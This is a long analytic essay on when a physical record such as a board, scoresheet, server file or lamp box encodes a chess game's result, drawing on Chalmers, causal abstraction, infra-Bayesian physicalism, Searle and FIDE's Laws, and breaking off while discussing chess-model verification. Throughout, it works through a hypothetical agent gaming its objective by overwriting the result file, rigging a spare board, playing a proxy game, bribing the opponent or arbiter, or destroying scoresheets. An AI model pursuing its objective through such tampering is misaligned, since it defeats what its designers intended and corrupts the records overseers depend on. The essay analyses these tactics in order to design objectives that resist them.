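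Unfortunately, the remaining maps include some of the worst. The map that classifies every state as a win is extremely simple. If the designer forbids maps that give only one answer, the agent can use "win if the first bit is 1" or "win if the first bit is 0". Whatever state the chip is in, one of these two maps classifies it as a win.

A limit on complexity can also favour the clock over the real board. A typical game might last 80 moves, counting both players', with about 30 legal options for each move. Specifying a move takes about five bits, so a table that turns clock readings into a particular game needs about 400 bits. A program that recognises carved pieces in photographs may contain millions of numbers. A digital clock is much easier to read, so the invented map from the clock could easily be shorter than the genuine map from the board. The memory manager's record of where McClamrock's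 variable is stored might also be complicated, but it is legitimate.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for the agent's table, a very short program can describe the table. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs describing the same map differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and this limit is the same for every map. But the limit could exceed the 400 bits in question here.

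The comparison is fairer over many games. The program that recognises pieces is long, but it works for every game, while the clock needs a new table for each one. After a thousand games the tables would take up about 400,000 bits, and the piece recogniser would still be the same length.

### Fixing the map before the outcome

The clock's table works only because somebody wrote it after deciding how the game should go. If the agent had to announce the table before the first move, it would have to guess every move by both players. With 30 equally likely choices for each move, the chance of guessing 80 moves in a row correctly is about one in 10¹¹⁸.

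This is a much stronger test than simplicity, and it could also apply to devices that nobody foresaw. The designer could count a new device only if its builder announces the map first and the device then follows the game for some number of moves. The chance of matching ten moves by luck is less than one in 500 trillion.

But a map fixed in advance can still contain a trick. Suppose the agent builds a device that copies the tournament board and announces a map that decodes the device's state in the usual way before move 40 and as checkmate by White from move 40 onwards. The device passes every test before move 40. Nelson Goodman made a similar point about evidence with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both grue and green.

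The designer could reject this map because the extra clause makes it more complicated, so simplicity and advance notice work better together. Even together, though, they don't prevent the agent from changing the device. If everyone agrees beforehand that on, off, on means a win, the agent can switch the lamps to that pattern instead of reinterpreting them.

### Charging for the work the map does

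A third reply is to check whether the device or the map does the computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson develops this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The essay discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess because some map turns the motion of its water into good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays just as well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, no matter who interprets it or what they have in mind.

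The test works well on the clock. A clock that can show 81 different readings supplies at most 6.3 bits, which only indicate how far through the table to look. The table supplies all 400 bits of the game, so you could throw away the clock and still have every move. With a scoresheet, the information about the game is on the paper, and you would lose the moves without it. The rules for reading chess notation are the same for every game and contain no information about who won this one.

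Aaronson's version is about computing time, which matters most when the answer is hard to work out. Suppose White is a rook up, and the agent says that the board already encodes a win because White can force checkmate. The map from this board to "win" would have to search through the continuations, so it would do the work that the players are supposed to do. Computer scientists have proved that, for chess generalized to n-by-n boards, the time needed to determine who can force a win grows exponentially with n. But a computer can quickly check whether a king is already in checkmate, so a limit on computing time would exclude few maps that only test for checkmate.

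The penalty is also less useful when only the result is encoded. "On, off, on means a win" and "on, off, on means a loss" each add only one bit to what anyone could read from the lamps. In a single game, that is too little to show whether the result comes from the lamps or from the map. Over a thousand games the difference would be clear, because a map for lamps unrelated to the games would have to supply about a thousand bits.

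The agent has arranged the spare chess set in the next room with Black's king in checkmate. This set passes all three tests. The map for reading it is the ordinary one for any wooden board, which people fixed centuries before this game began. That map is no more complicated than the one for the tournament board, and it adds no information about the position, because the pieces already contain all of it. But the agent placed those pieces by hand, and their arrangement didn't result from the moves of the game, so a test that excludes the set has to consider causes, as David Chalmers did in his reply to Putnam.

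## Can causal structure decide which physical states are encodings?

If White had blundered at move ten of the tournament game, the pieces of the spare set in the next room would still be on the same squares. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) uses counterfactuals like this against Putnam's argument that it does. He argues that Putnam matched the rock to a single run of a machine, and that matching it to the machine itself is much harder.

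### Transitions that never happen

A machine's rules cover what it would do from every state, including states it never enters. Putnam's map labels only the states that the rock passes through in a few minutes, and Chalmers finds two faults in it. First, the labelled states followed one another only because the weather stayed as it was. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have gone into a state that the map doesn't label. Second, the machine's rules may also lead from C, a state it doesn't enter in those minutes, to D. Some state of the rock must then correspond to C and lead to a state that corresponds to D, but Putnam's map doesn't include one.

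Chalmers therefore requires a map under which every transition in the rules has a reliable physical counterpart, however the system came to be in the state where the transition starts. Let T be the physical dynamics, so that T(s) is the state that follows s, and let δ be the rule that gives the next state of the machine. The map f passes if

f(T(s)) = δ(f(s)) for every s in the domain of f

You can let the physical system run and then read it, or read it first and then apply the rule, and you get the same answer. A game also has moves. If i is a physical event, such as a hand moving a piece, and g(i) is the move it counts as, the condition becomes

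f(T(s, i)) = δ(f(s), g(i))

for every s in the domain and every i that counts as a legal move there.

Haugeland's dominoes pass the test, since switching a triad always corresponds to a jump on the peg board. The equation holds for every legal move in all 8.6 billion arrangements, nearly all of which nobody has seen.

The clock fails at the first move. Its table puts White's pawn on e4 at 3:01 whichever move White makes, so the table is correct for only one of White's 20 legal first moves.

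Chalmers shows that a clock and a dial, meaning anything that stays where you set it, together satisfy the condition for implementing any finite machine that takes no input. The clock steps through one run of the machine, and the other dial settings supply runs from any states that the first run missed. Chalmers concludes that machines without input are too simple to be interesting, because they can only follow fixed paths. A clock and a dial can therefore implement a recording of a chess game, which takes no input, but not a game that takes the players' choices of move as input.

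In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine running a given program on a given input. Bishop's subject is consciousness, and he concludes that if the argument is right, the program a brain runs can't explain feelings. It does seem odd that what you feel now could depend on transitions your brain never makes. But a chess designer doesn't face this difficulty, and can stipulate that something counts as an encoding only if it could have turned out differently.

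For a record, the condition has to apply to the process that produced it. A scoresheet in a drawer no longer responds to anything once the game is over, but it still encodes the result because the players would have written something else if they had played differently.

### What the designer still has to fix

If the designer settles which physical state counts as the starting position and which physical events count as which moves, the equation determines f for every state that play can reach. After each move, f must return the position the rule gives. This excludes the trick map that reads a copy of the board normally until move 40 and as checkmate afterwards, because the position at move 40 has to follow from the one before it. It also excludes the spare set.

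If the designer leaves these two things open, the equation permits a disastrous map. The rules of chess treat the two colours alike, except that White moves first. A map can therefore swap the colours of all the pieces, turn the board upside down to match, and swap whose turn it is. Every legal move becomes another legal move, so the equation still holds, but a board on which Black has checkmated White now encodes a win for White. The starting position rules this map out, because the map makes Black move first. The eight maps for the dominoes show the same ambiguity, but it is harmless there because all eight give the same answer about whether the last peg is in the centre.

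Chalmers worried that his condition was still too weak. A device that prints zero whatever number you type in can be given a dial and a memory that lists every input. It then satisfies the condition for a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints zero either way, although nothing in the device checks for primes. This result is less troubling for chess, because a list of inputs is a scoresheet, which everyone accepts as a record of the game.

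His remedy was to divide the machine's state into parts and require a separate physical region for each. False matches are then possible only if every region stores information about the whole previous state. To produce a false match, a system with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

This remedy is too strict for chess. A wooden board has a region for each square, but no part of a scoresheet corresponds to the square e4. Chalmers noticed a similar problem with computers that store a value wherever there is free memory, and suggested a two-stage definition. First, the physical system implements a structure whose parts correspond to parts of the system. Then a mathematical relation connects that structure to the computation we care about. On this definition, each entry on the scoresheet encodes a move,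 and the list of moves determines the position.

### Reaching in and changing something

The equation doesn't distinguish the board from the server file as long as people only play chess. To distinguish them, you have to intervene, and the theory of causal abstraction describes what should happen when you do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents the theory as a successor to Chalmers's account.

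A causal model is a set of variables, with a function for each that calculates its value from some of the others. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, whatever its function would have given. Let P be a detailed physical model and C a coarser one. Run(P) is the set of values that P's variables end up with, and P with the subscript i is the model after intervention i. If τ translates detailed states into coarse ones and ω does the same for interventions, C is an exact abstraction of P when

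τ(Run(Pᵢ)) = Run(C_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. This has the same form as the earlier equation, with interventions in place of moves.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such a match doesn't show where the physical system represents each coarse variable. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, which does show this by giving each coarse variable its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups.

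Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small neural network that takes two pairs of inputs and computes whether the pairs either both match or both differ. Two units compare the first pair by subtracting one input from the other, in opposite orders, and replacing any negative result with zero. Both units are therefore zero only if the two inputs are equal. The coarse variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to these two units together, and setting both to zero by hand makes the network continue as if the pair had matched.

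You can test the tournament hall in the same way. Suppose an operator copies each move from the board to the server, and someone interferes in the middle of the game without anyone noticing:

| Intervention | What it changes afterwards |
|---|---|
| Moving a knight on the board | the rest of the game and every record of it |
| Altering an earlier move on White's scoresheet | that scoresheet |
| Editing the server file | the file and the display |
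| Rewiring the display | the display |

From a thousand honest games alone, the designer could not choose between L, the result on the board, and F, the result in the file. Editing the file once shows the difference, because the players carry on as before. Causal structure therefore has an advantage over natural latents, which depend only on what people observe.

This advantage is limited because interventions reveal which things depend on which, and the organisers can change that. On a chess website, the players see whatever the server sends them, so editing the file changes the rest of the game, and the file carries the position. Even in the hall, once the game is over, no further move depends on the board, but the prize money may depend on the file. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes a related criticism of the standard exact theory, which assumes a fixed environment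 and doesn't address how the abstraction depends on it.

Physical systems also match their rules only approximately. Suppose the server loses one move in every thousand games. Strictly speaking, it perfectly implements a slightly different procedure with the fault built in, rather than a record of chess. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same problem for a network that gets one input wrong. If we always preferred the exact description, nothing could be a mistake. To call something an error, we need a reason to prefer a description that fits less well, perhaps that it is simpler or that a larger system corrects departures from it.

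This applies to tampering too. We can accurately describe the overwritten file, in causal terms, as containing whatever the agent last typed. It is a false record only if we judge it as a record of the game.

### When every network fits every algorithm

A designer may want to find the position inside the agent as well as in the hall, to attach the objective to the agent's own variable for it. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it tries to identify the algorithms neural networks use. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a foundation for it.

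Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers first redescribe the state of a layer and then look for groups of variables in the new description. In an earlier experiment on the matching-pairs task, Geiger and others found no suitable groups among the units, but did find them after rotating the space of the layer's activity. A rotation is a linear function, and most researchers use only linear functions, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

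Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if any reversible function is allowed. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
- Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
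- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The result covers the interventions researchers normally use, which copy values from a run on one input into a run on another. The second assumption gives the network the equivalent of Chalmers's memory for inputs. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough function can extract any intermediate step from that layer.

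Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such functions in practice, measuring how often the network's output after a transplant agreed with the algorithm's. On the matching-pairs task, with a three-layer network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Earlier researchers had taken such differences as evidence about where the network stores its variables. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared and agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still reached more than 80 per cent agreement on untrained networks with random weights.

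They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named friends gives something to the other. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do it, but the non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't apply to untrained models because they don't solve the task. Much of the ability to do the task must have been in the non-linear maps, as it was with the clock's table.

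However, the maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the fitting sentences. Sutter and colleagues suggest making generalisation an important part of the test, but they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and they accept that the strange maps show implementation in a minimal sense, because someone who had such a map could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, which it can do only if the variables fit the way the network works. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to tell whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the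 price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

This reply is convincing, but according to *Parasite Features* (2026), even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, while more flexible linear maps made false discoveries more likely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can connect the same detailed model to the same coarse one, so a good match may not be the only one.

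The dilemma is less serious for encodings in the hall than for those inside the agent. If the designer has fixed the start and the moves, a permissive search of the hall will find too many encodings of the true position, such as a scrambled video of the game, but it won't find a false win in a device that keeps responding to the moves. Inside the agent, a powerful enough map might find "the position" in a network that has never learned chess, and an objective attached to that variable would be unrelated to anything the agent understands.

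### An objective over computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) defines an agent's objective over the computations that the universe runs, rather than over physical objects. The agent can change its physical theory completely, for instance from atoms to quantum fields, without changing what its objective refers to.

They considered translating each new theory into the terms of the old one, as de Blanc does, but thought that absurd hypotheses would then need too little extra complexity. If a hypothesis already has to include a rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields, adding that the constants of physics change when all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex.

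In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a *computational universe* assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most of these universes contain mistakes. For example, 7 × 9 is 63 in one and 42 in another. If all the computational universes compatible with a complete physical history agree on a program's output, that program has run somewhere in the history. If some give 63 and others 42, nothing in the history depended on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that in this case nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

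The *bridge transform* turns joint beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about which computations run. It lets you change the answers to computations freely, as long as you preserve what can be learned about them from the physical world. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The difference between these probabilities, 0.7, measures how much the lamp's behaviour depends on the program. By a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, the probability that the program isn't running is then at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be on for both outputs, the program might not be running at all.

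This works only if the agent is uncertain about the outputs. An agent that was sure what 2 + 2 equals would find the answer compatible with every physical history, and would conclude that the universe is always calculating it. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy said in a 2022 interview (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*) that she and her colleagues developed it for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe can't assume this, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

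A designer could use the theory to define an objective over the program that plays through a chess game and returns its result. Any physical implementation would be acceptable, whether it used wood, ink, lamps or a device nobody has thought of. One commenter doubted that this solves the problem of matching an objective to a new ontology. Kosoy answered that it does, because the theory takes computations to be the correct ontology and includes methods for translating other goals into it. The designer therefore has to accept that a goal is about computations, which is much easier for chess than for diamond. Kosoy and Appel suggest treating diamond through simulations of the physics that defines it, but a diamond maximiser built this way might count simulated diamonds as diamonds.

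The original theory also had a strange consequence, called the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but can never rule it out, since a closer look at the world could still reveal it. An agent that prepares for the worst will therefore assume that any harmful computation is already running, and will do nothing to prevent it. In effect, its objective can never count an additional computation as bad. Under that objective, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world full of suffering never makes things worse.

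In chess, such an agent could prefer winning to losing, but it couldn't prefer not playing to losing. It would also have to rank a universe with a lost game and a won game at least as high as one with only the won game. After losing in the hall, the agent could run a won game somewhere else and be just as satisfied as if the loss had never happened.

Kosoy and Appel knew that people don't have preferences like this. They suggested that humans might not be perfect physicalists, that the mathematics might be wrong, or that we should accept the odd conclusions. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory.

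*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. The agent can now believe that a program isn't running, and its objective can count some computations as harmful. But an agent that knows nothing about how physics and computations are connected becomes certain that there is no connection, and learning more can bring back possibilities it had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 essay calls the lack of a theory of learning the largest remaining gap, so it isn't yet clear whether the new transform works for an agent that has to learn about its world.

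### The second game

Suppose White is still a rook down in the tournament. The agent invites a beginner to the spare board in the next room, plays a proper game as White and wins.

A game won against a beginner passes every causal test for encoding a win. The game began from the starting position, and the beginner chose each move freely. If the beginner had defended better, the pieces would have ended up elsewhere. Moving a knight halfway through would have changed the rest of the game. The usual map for reading the board supplies none of the computation. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the universe has run the computation, and where it ran is irrelevant.

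Chalmers allowed that one physical system can implement several computations at once, as a computer does when it runs two programs. He suggested attributing a mind to a system together with a particular computation. That distinguishes two different programs, but not the two boards here, because the same rules are running on both.

The objective therefore has to specify which game it concerns. Describing the tournament game by its moves so far isn't enough, because the agent could repeat those moves on the spare board with an accomplice and continue until the accomplice blunders into checkmate. The second game would fit the description too, since it began with the same moves.

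The two games differ in their physical start and in which events count as moves, both of which the designer had to fix for the equation. If only moves by the tournament opponent at the tournament table count as Black's, the accomplice's moves are irrelevant. We can write the objective as R(h_g), where h_g is the history of game g. But g is not a task variable, because the rules for moving the pieces don't distinguish one game from another. To specify g, the designer must refer to particular people, a table and a time. Even a task-scoped objective therefore needs one link to the physical world, and somebody has to decide what that link covers if the players change tables or have to restart after a power cut.

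## Do the rules of a game settle which record counts?

If a power cut interrupted a chess tournament, the arbiter, who supervises the games, would decide how to restart. The arbiter works from written rules, which cover some of the ways records can go wrong. If those rules determine what the position is, a designer could aim the agent's objective at that position without specifying in advance which boards, files or lamps count.

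### Facts that exist because people accept them

John Searle, who argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, gave a similar account of money, marriage and games. He distinguished rules that regulate things people could do anyway, such as driving, from *constitutive rules*, which create the activity they govern. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, pushing a carved piece to a certain square counts as a knight move, some knight moves count as check, and some checks count as checkmate. In a tournament, checkmate counts as a win, and the win counts as a point.

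Searle calls the result a *status function*, a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things only because people accept it as money. Status functions also bring rights and duties. For example, a win gives White a right to the point and perhaps to prize money.

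On this account, an accepted procedure creates a win, and no physical pattern is enough on its own. This helps with two cases that were problems for a list of permitted encodings. The agent's three-lamp box doesn't encode a win, whatever its lamps show, because nobody accepts a procedure in which it does. The organisers' new electronic board counts as soon as the organisers and players accept it.

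There may be no physical object that serves as X. In blindfold chess, for instance, the players can call out their moves without a board. Searle's own example is money in a bank, which exists only as a record on a computer disk. He writes that changes in how much money you have consist entirely in changes to this record. Taken literally, this means that a thief who edited the bank's file would own the money. But banks reverse such entries when they find them, because people accept a procedure for changing the record, and the thief didn't follow it.

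Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, two philosophers of social science, tried to reduce constitutive rules to ordinary instructions that people have an interest in following. Their rule for property was roughly "use the land if you occupied it first, and otherwise don't". Searle replied that such instructions leave out the owner's right to the land. The difference matters if the tournament organisers pay the prize according to an overwritten server file. In a description of behaviour alone, the file determines who gets paid. But if the accepted rule is that the winner gets the prize, White has no right to the money after losing.

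### Can a cheat win?

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that nobody can win a game by cheating, because winning a game requires playing it, and playing it requires obeying its rules. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he described playing a game as pursuing a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. The rules of golf, for example, forbid carrying the ball to the hole by hand.

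*Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports* (MacRae, 2023) reviews the long argument over this claim. Three critics attacked it in 1981. Oliver Leaman argued that cheats obey most of the rules because they want to win the game, not destroy it. Craig Lehman gave the example of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher who many fans believed threw illegal spitballs. Lehman argued that it would be absurd to say nobody played baseball whenever Perry pitched. Fred D'Agostino argued that a sport includes unwritten conventions for applying its rules, which allow some rule-breaking.

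MacRae agrees that Suits was wrong about sports but thinks these are poor reasons. Most of what a bank robber does inside the bank is legal too, so the number of rules a cheat obeys is irrelevant. D'Agostino's conventions guide officials' decisions, but officials don't catch successful cheats. Custom can also support the opposite conclusion. Randolph Feezell, who defended Suits, replied to Lehman that throwing a spitball isn't really cheating because spitballs are a customary part of baseball.

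MacRae's own answer depends on the difference between an act that is void and an act that brings a penalty. A court disregards an invalid will, but it punishes someone for forging a will. In hockey, a player who holds a faster opponent gets a penalty and the match continues. Fouls are therefore part of the sport, and a team can win with the help of fouls the referee misses. By contrast, MacRae thinks an illegal chess move is void, because the point of chess is to test strategy and such a move shows nothing about strategy. Suits's claim would then be true of chess.

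If an agent's objective is to win in Suits's sense, it gains nothing by secretly moving a knight to a better square, even if nobody finds out. This is an advantage over penalties, which deter an agent only when somebody is likely to catch it.

But if cheating means that nobody really played the game, the cheat hasn't lost either. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and White is a rook down, with a 5 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of drawing and an 85 per cent chance of losing. White's expected score is 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80. If the designer gives a game spoiled by cheating a score of 0, White does better by cheating immediately and has no reason to hide it. The designer can remove this incentive by scoring the agent's own violations as losses.

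### When the board is wrong

FIDE's Laws of Chess cover many of these situations, and the 2023 version is still current. The Council of FIDE sent a draft of new Laws to a working group in August 2026, and the decisions that FIDE had published by 24 November don't include its adoption. Here is what FIDE currently requires:

| What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| A player displaces some pieces | The player must "re-establish the correct position in his/her own time" (Article 7.4.1). |
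| Someone finds during the game that a piece is on the wrong square | The players return to the position before the error. If they can't determine it, they continue from "the last identifiable position prior to the irregularity" (7.6). |
| Someone finds during the game that a player has completed an illegal move | The players go back in the same way (7.5.1), and the opponent gets two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game (7.5.5). |
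| Both players sign for the wrong result | "Even if incorrect, this result shall stand, unless the arbiter decides otherwise" (8.7). |

The most detailed instructions about conflicting records apply to games between a sighted player and a blind one, who may each use their own board. If the two boards show different positions, the arbiter and the players consult both scoresheets. If the scoresheets agree, the player whose board doesn't match them must correct it. If they differ, the game goes back to the last point where the scoresheets agree (D.2.9).

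FIDE also restricts what counts as evidence. Players must record moves in algebraic notation, which fixes the encoding map, and with a few exceptions they may not write a move down before making it. Screens in the hall may show the position, but a player "may not make a claim relying only on information shown in this manner" (6.12.2).

None of the physical records settles what the position is. The phrase "correct position" would be pointless if the position were whatever stood on the board. If the players discover that the board is the wrong way round, they transfer the position to a correctly placed board and continue the game (7.2.2).

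The arbiter has broad authority over all this. According to the glossary, the arbiter must use judgement in about 39 places in the Laws. The arbiter can impose penalties ranging from a warning to loss of the game and expulsion from the tournament. The Laws can't cover every situation, so under the preface arbiters should decide new cases by analogy with those the Laws do cover. Players can normally appeal against a decision, even after signing the scoresheet (11.10).

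These provisions fit Suits's claim less well than MacRae suggests. FIDE both cancels and penalises an illegal move. For checkmate to win the game, only the mating move has to be legal (5.1.1). If White makes an illegal move at move 20 that nobody notices, then gives checkmate legally at move 40, White has won unless the arbiter intervenes. In rapid chess with limited supervision, an illegal move stands once the opponent has replied to it, unless the players agree to correct it (A.5.2). So even in chess, whether an illegal move counts depends partly on whether anyone notices it.

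### Defining the position by its history

The way FIDE corrects errors suggests a definition. The position of this game is whatever results from the legal moves that these two players have actually made since it began. Let p₀ be the starting position, and let δ(p, m) be the position that the rules give after move m in position p. If the moves so far are m₁ to mₙ, the current position is

pₙ = δ(… δ(δ(p₀, m₁), m₂) …, mₙ)

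This treats every carrier, including the wooden board, as evidence about pₙ. If the agent overwrites the server file with "1–0", it adds no move to the list, so the position stays the same. If it slides a rook to a better square while Black is looking away, the board becomes inaccurate. The moves played against the beginner in the next room don't count either, because they belong to a different game.

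The definition also means the designer doesn't have to classify new encodings. If the agent builds a lamp box that tracks the game, the box is one more record, and changing its lamps can't create a win. The designer still has to specify which physical events count as moves.

Under FIDE's rules, a player makes an ordinary move by releasing a piece on its new square, and completes it by pressing the clock (4.7, 6.2.1). A player who can't move the pieces may have an assistant, if the arbiter accepts one (4.9). An agent without hands would need something similar. Suppose it announces a knight move to f3 and the assistant puts the knight on e2, which is also legal. The designer must decide whether to count the move the agent chose or the one the assistant made.

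The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, compares an adult chess player with a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square. The adult may move without thinking about the rules but would appeal to them if anyone objected, so only the adult has followed a rule. To recognise a move, then, you may need to know something about the person who made it as well as how the piece moved.

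You also need to know who the players are. If someone impersonates Black, their moves are not the opponent's. But if the agent bribes the real opponent to blunder into checkmate, the game counts as a win under the definition, because every move is legal and the right person made it. The designer could add FIDE's rules on fair play, but then the list of moves would no longer be enough to work out who won.

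The definition also conflicts with the Laws in some honest games. Suppose the players discover at move 30 that a piece has been on the wrong square since move 25, and the last position they can identify is the one after move 20, so they continue from there. Moves 21 to 24 were legal and the players made them, but they no longer count. Under the simple definition, they are still part of the history, and the new moves may not be possible after them.

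Counting only the moves that stand under the Laws would give the agent a reason to tamper with the evidence, although it would repair the definition and also cover illegal moves that stand in rapid chess. If White lost a rook at move 22, White would benefit from displacing some pieces and destroying the scoresheets, so that the last identifiable position was the one after move 20. Under the simple definition, destroying the scoresheets achieves nothing, because the rook was still lost.

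In online games, it can also be unclear which rules the designer means. *The Rule Book* (Stenros and Montola, 2024) distinguishes formal rules, which people state explicitly, from material rules, which software, hardware and other physical conditions impose. If a fault in a chess website lets a rook move diagonally, the move breaks the formal rules of chess, but the game continues. An agent that learned the rules by trial and error on the website would learn the ones in the program. FIDE's Laws don't settle which rules the designer means, because they cover only games played over a board.

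### Results that officials declare

The list of moves determines the position but not always the result, which can depend on what a player or an official declares:

| What someone wants to know | What settles it | Do the moves alone determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| The position after move 30 | the legal moves | yes |
| Whether White gave checkmate | the position and the legality of the last move | yes |
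| Whether Black resigned | Black's declaration | no |
| Whether Black's time ran out | the arbiter's observation or a player's valid claim | no |
| Whether Black loses for carrying a phone | the arbiter, under the event's rules | no |

Resigning is what Searle calls a declaration, because saying that you resign makes it so. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out also makes it so, but is claiming that something happened as well. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) explains that the runner is then out for the purposes of the game "regardless of the facts", even if the umpire was mistaken or lying. Officials need this power because disputes have to end before play can continue.

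Hart argued that an official's ruling on the score can be final and still be wrong. A cricket scorer who is drunk or honestly mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved. That ruling is wrong because the scorer had a duty to apply the scoring rule. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer couldn't be wrong, and the players could only predict the rulings.

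An agent that maximises its official score is in effect playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Bribing or threatening the arbiter helps it as much as good chess does. If its objective is instead the score that a correct application of the rules would give, a corrupt ruling gains it nothing. The designer can specify this objective fairly exactly for checkmate, since the rules and the history of moves determine whether it has occurred.

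The right record is harder to identify when applying the rule takes judgement. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), a law review article, argues that even deciding whether a pitch is a strike depends on shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play, contrary to the common belief that an umpire's work is mechanical. A designer who wanted the "correct" call would have to specify whose interpretation to use, and the agent might then try to influence those people. FIDE's arbiters also have to use judgement, such as when deciding whether a player's behaviour has brought the game into disrepute.

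The agent could also try to change the rule. Hart thought a game survives occasional bad rulings, but that if they become frequent and the players accept them, they are playing a different game. If status functions depend on collective acceptance, as Searle holds, an agent that persuaded everyone to treat the server file as decisive would have changed what counts as winning. The designer can guard against this by using the Laws as they stood when the game began. But those Laws leave new situations to the arbiter's judgement, and an agent that can build new devices is likely to create such situations.

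## Do present AI systems track the position or its record?

To aim at the position defined by the rules, an agent has to track it, but the agent may see only a record, such as a list of moves. It could work out the position from the list, or it could just learn which entries usually follow which. Researchers can look for the position inside neural networks that play board games, but they need different evidence to find out whether a system pursues the position or its record. Some of that evidence comes from models that can change how their own work is scored.

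### Boards inside a network

This research began with Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only the names of the squares in the order of play, and learned to continue the list. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

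Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity, in this case what is on each square. The best of their non-linear probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, but linear probes were always wrong about more than 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares.

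Both groups also changed the internal board and watched what the network did. When Nanda and colleagues flipped one disc, the network's list of legal moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. So the network was using the internal board to choose moves. It was also using something else, because from about the middle of the game it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right.

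Whether a model tracks the position depends heavily on the games it was trained on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. When two sequences of moves lead to the same position, this version may treat a next move as legal after one sequence and illegal after the other. In Othello, the legal moves depend only on the discs and whose turn it is, so a model that tracked the position would treat the two sequences alike. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also made most of its games invalid.

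### Chess models under attack

A more demanding test is to look for legal games that make a model fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a chess model sound if it always continues a legal game with a legal move. A single counterexample shows that a model isn't sound, while showing that it is would mean checking every possible game.

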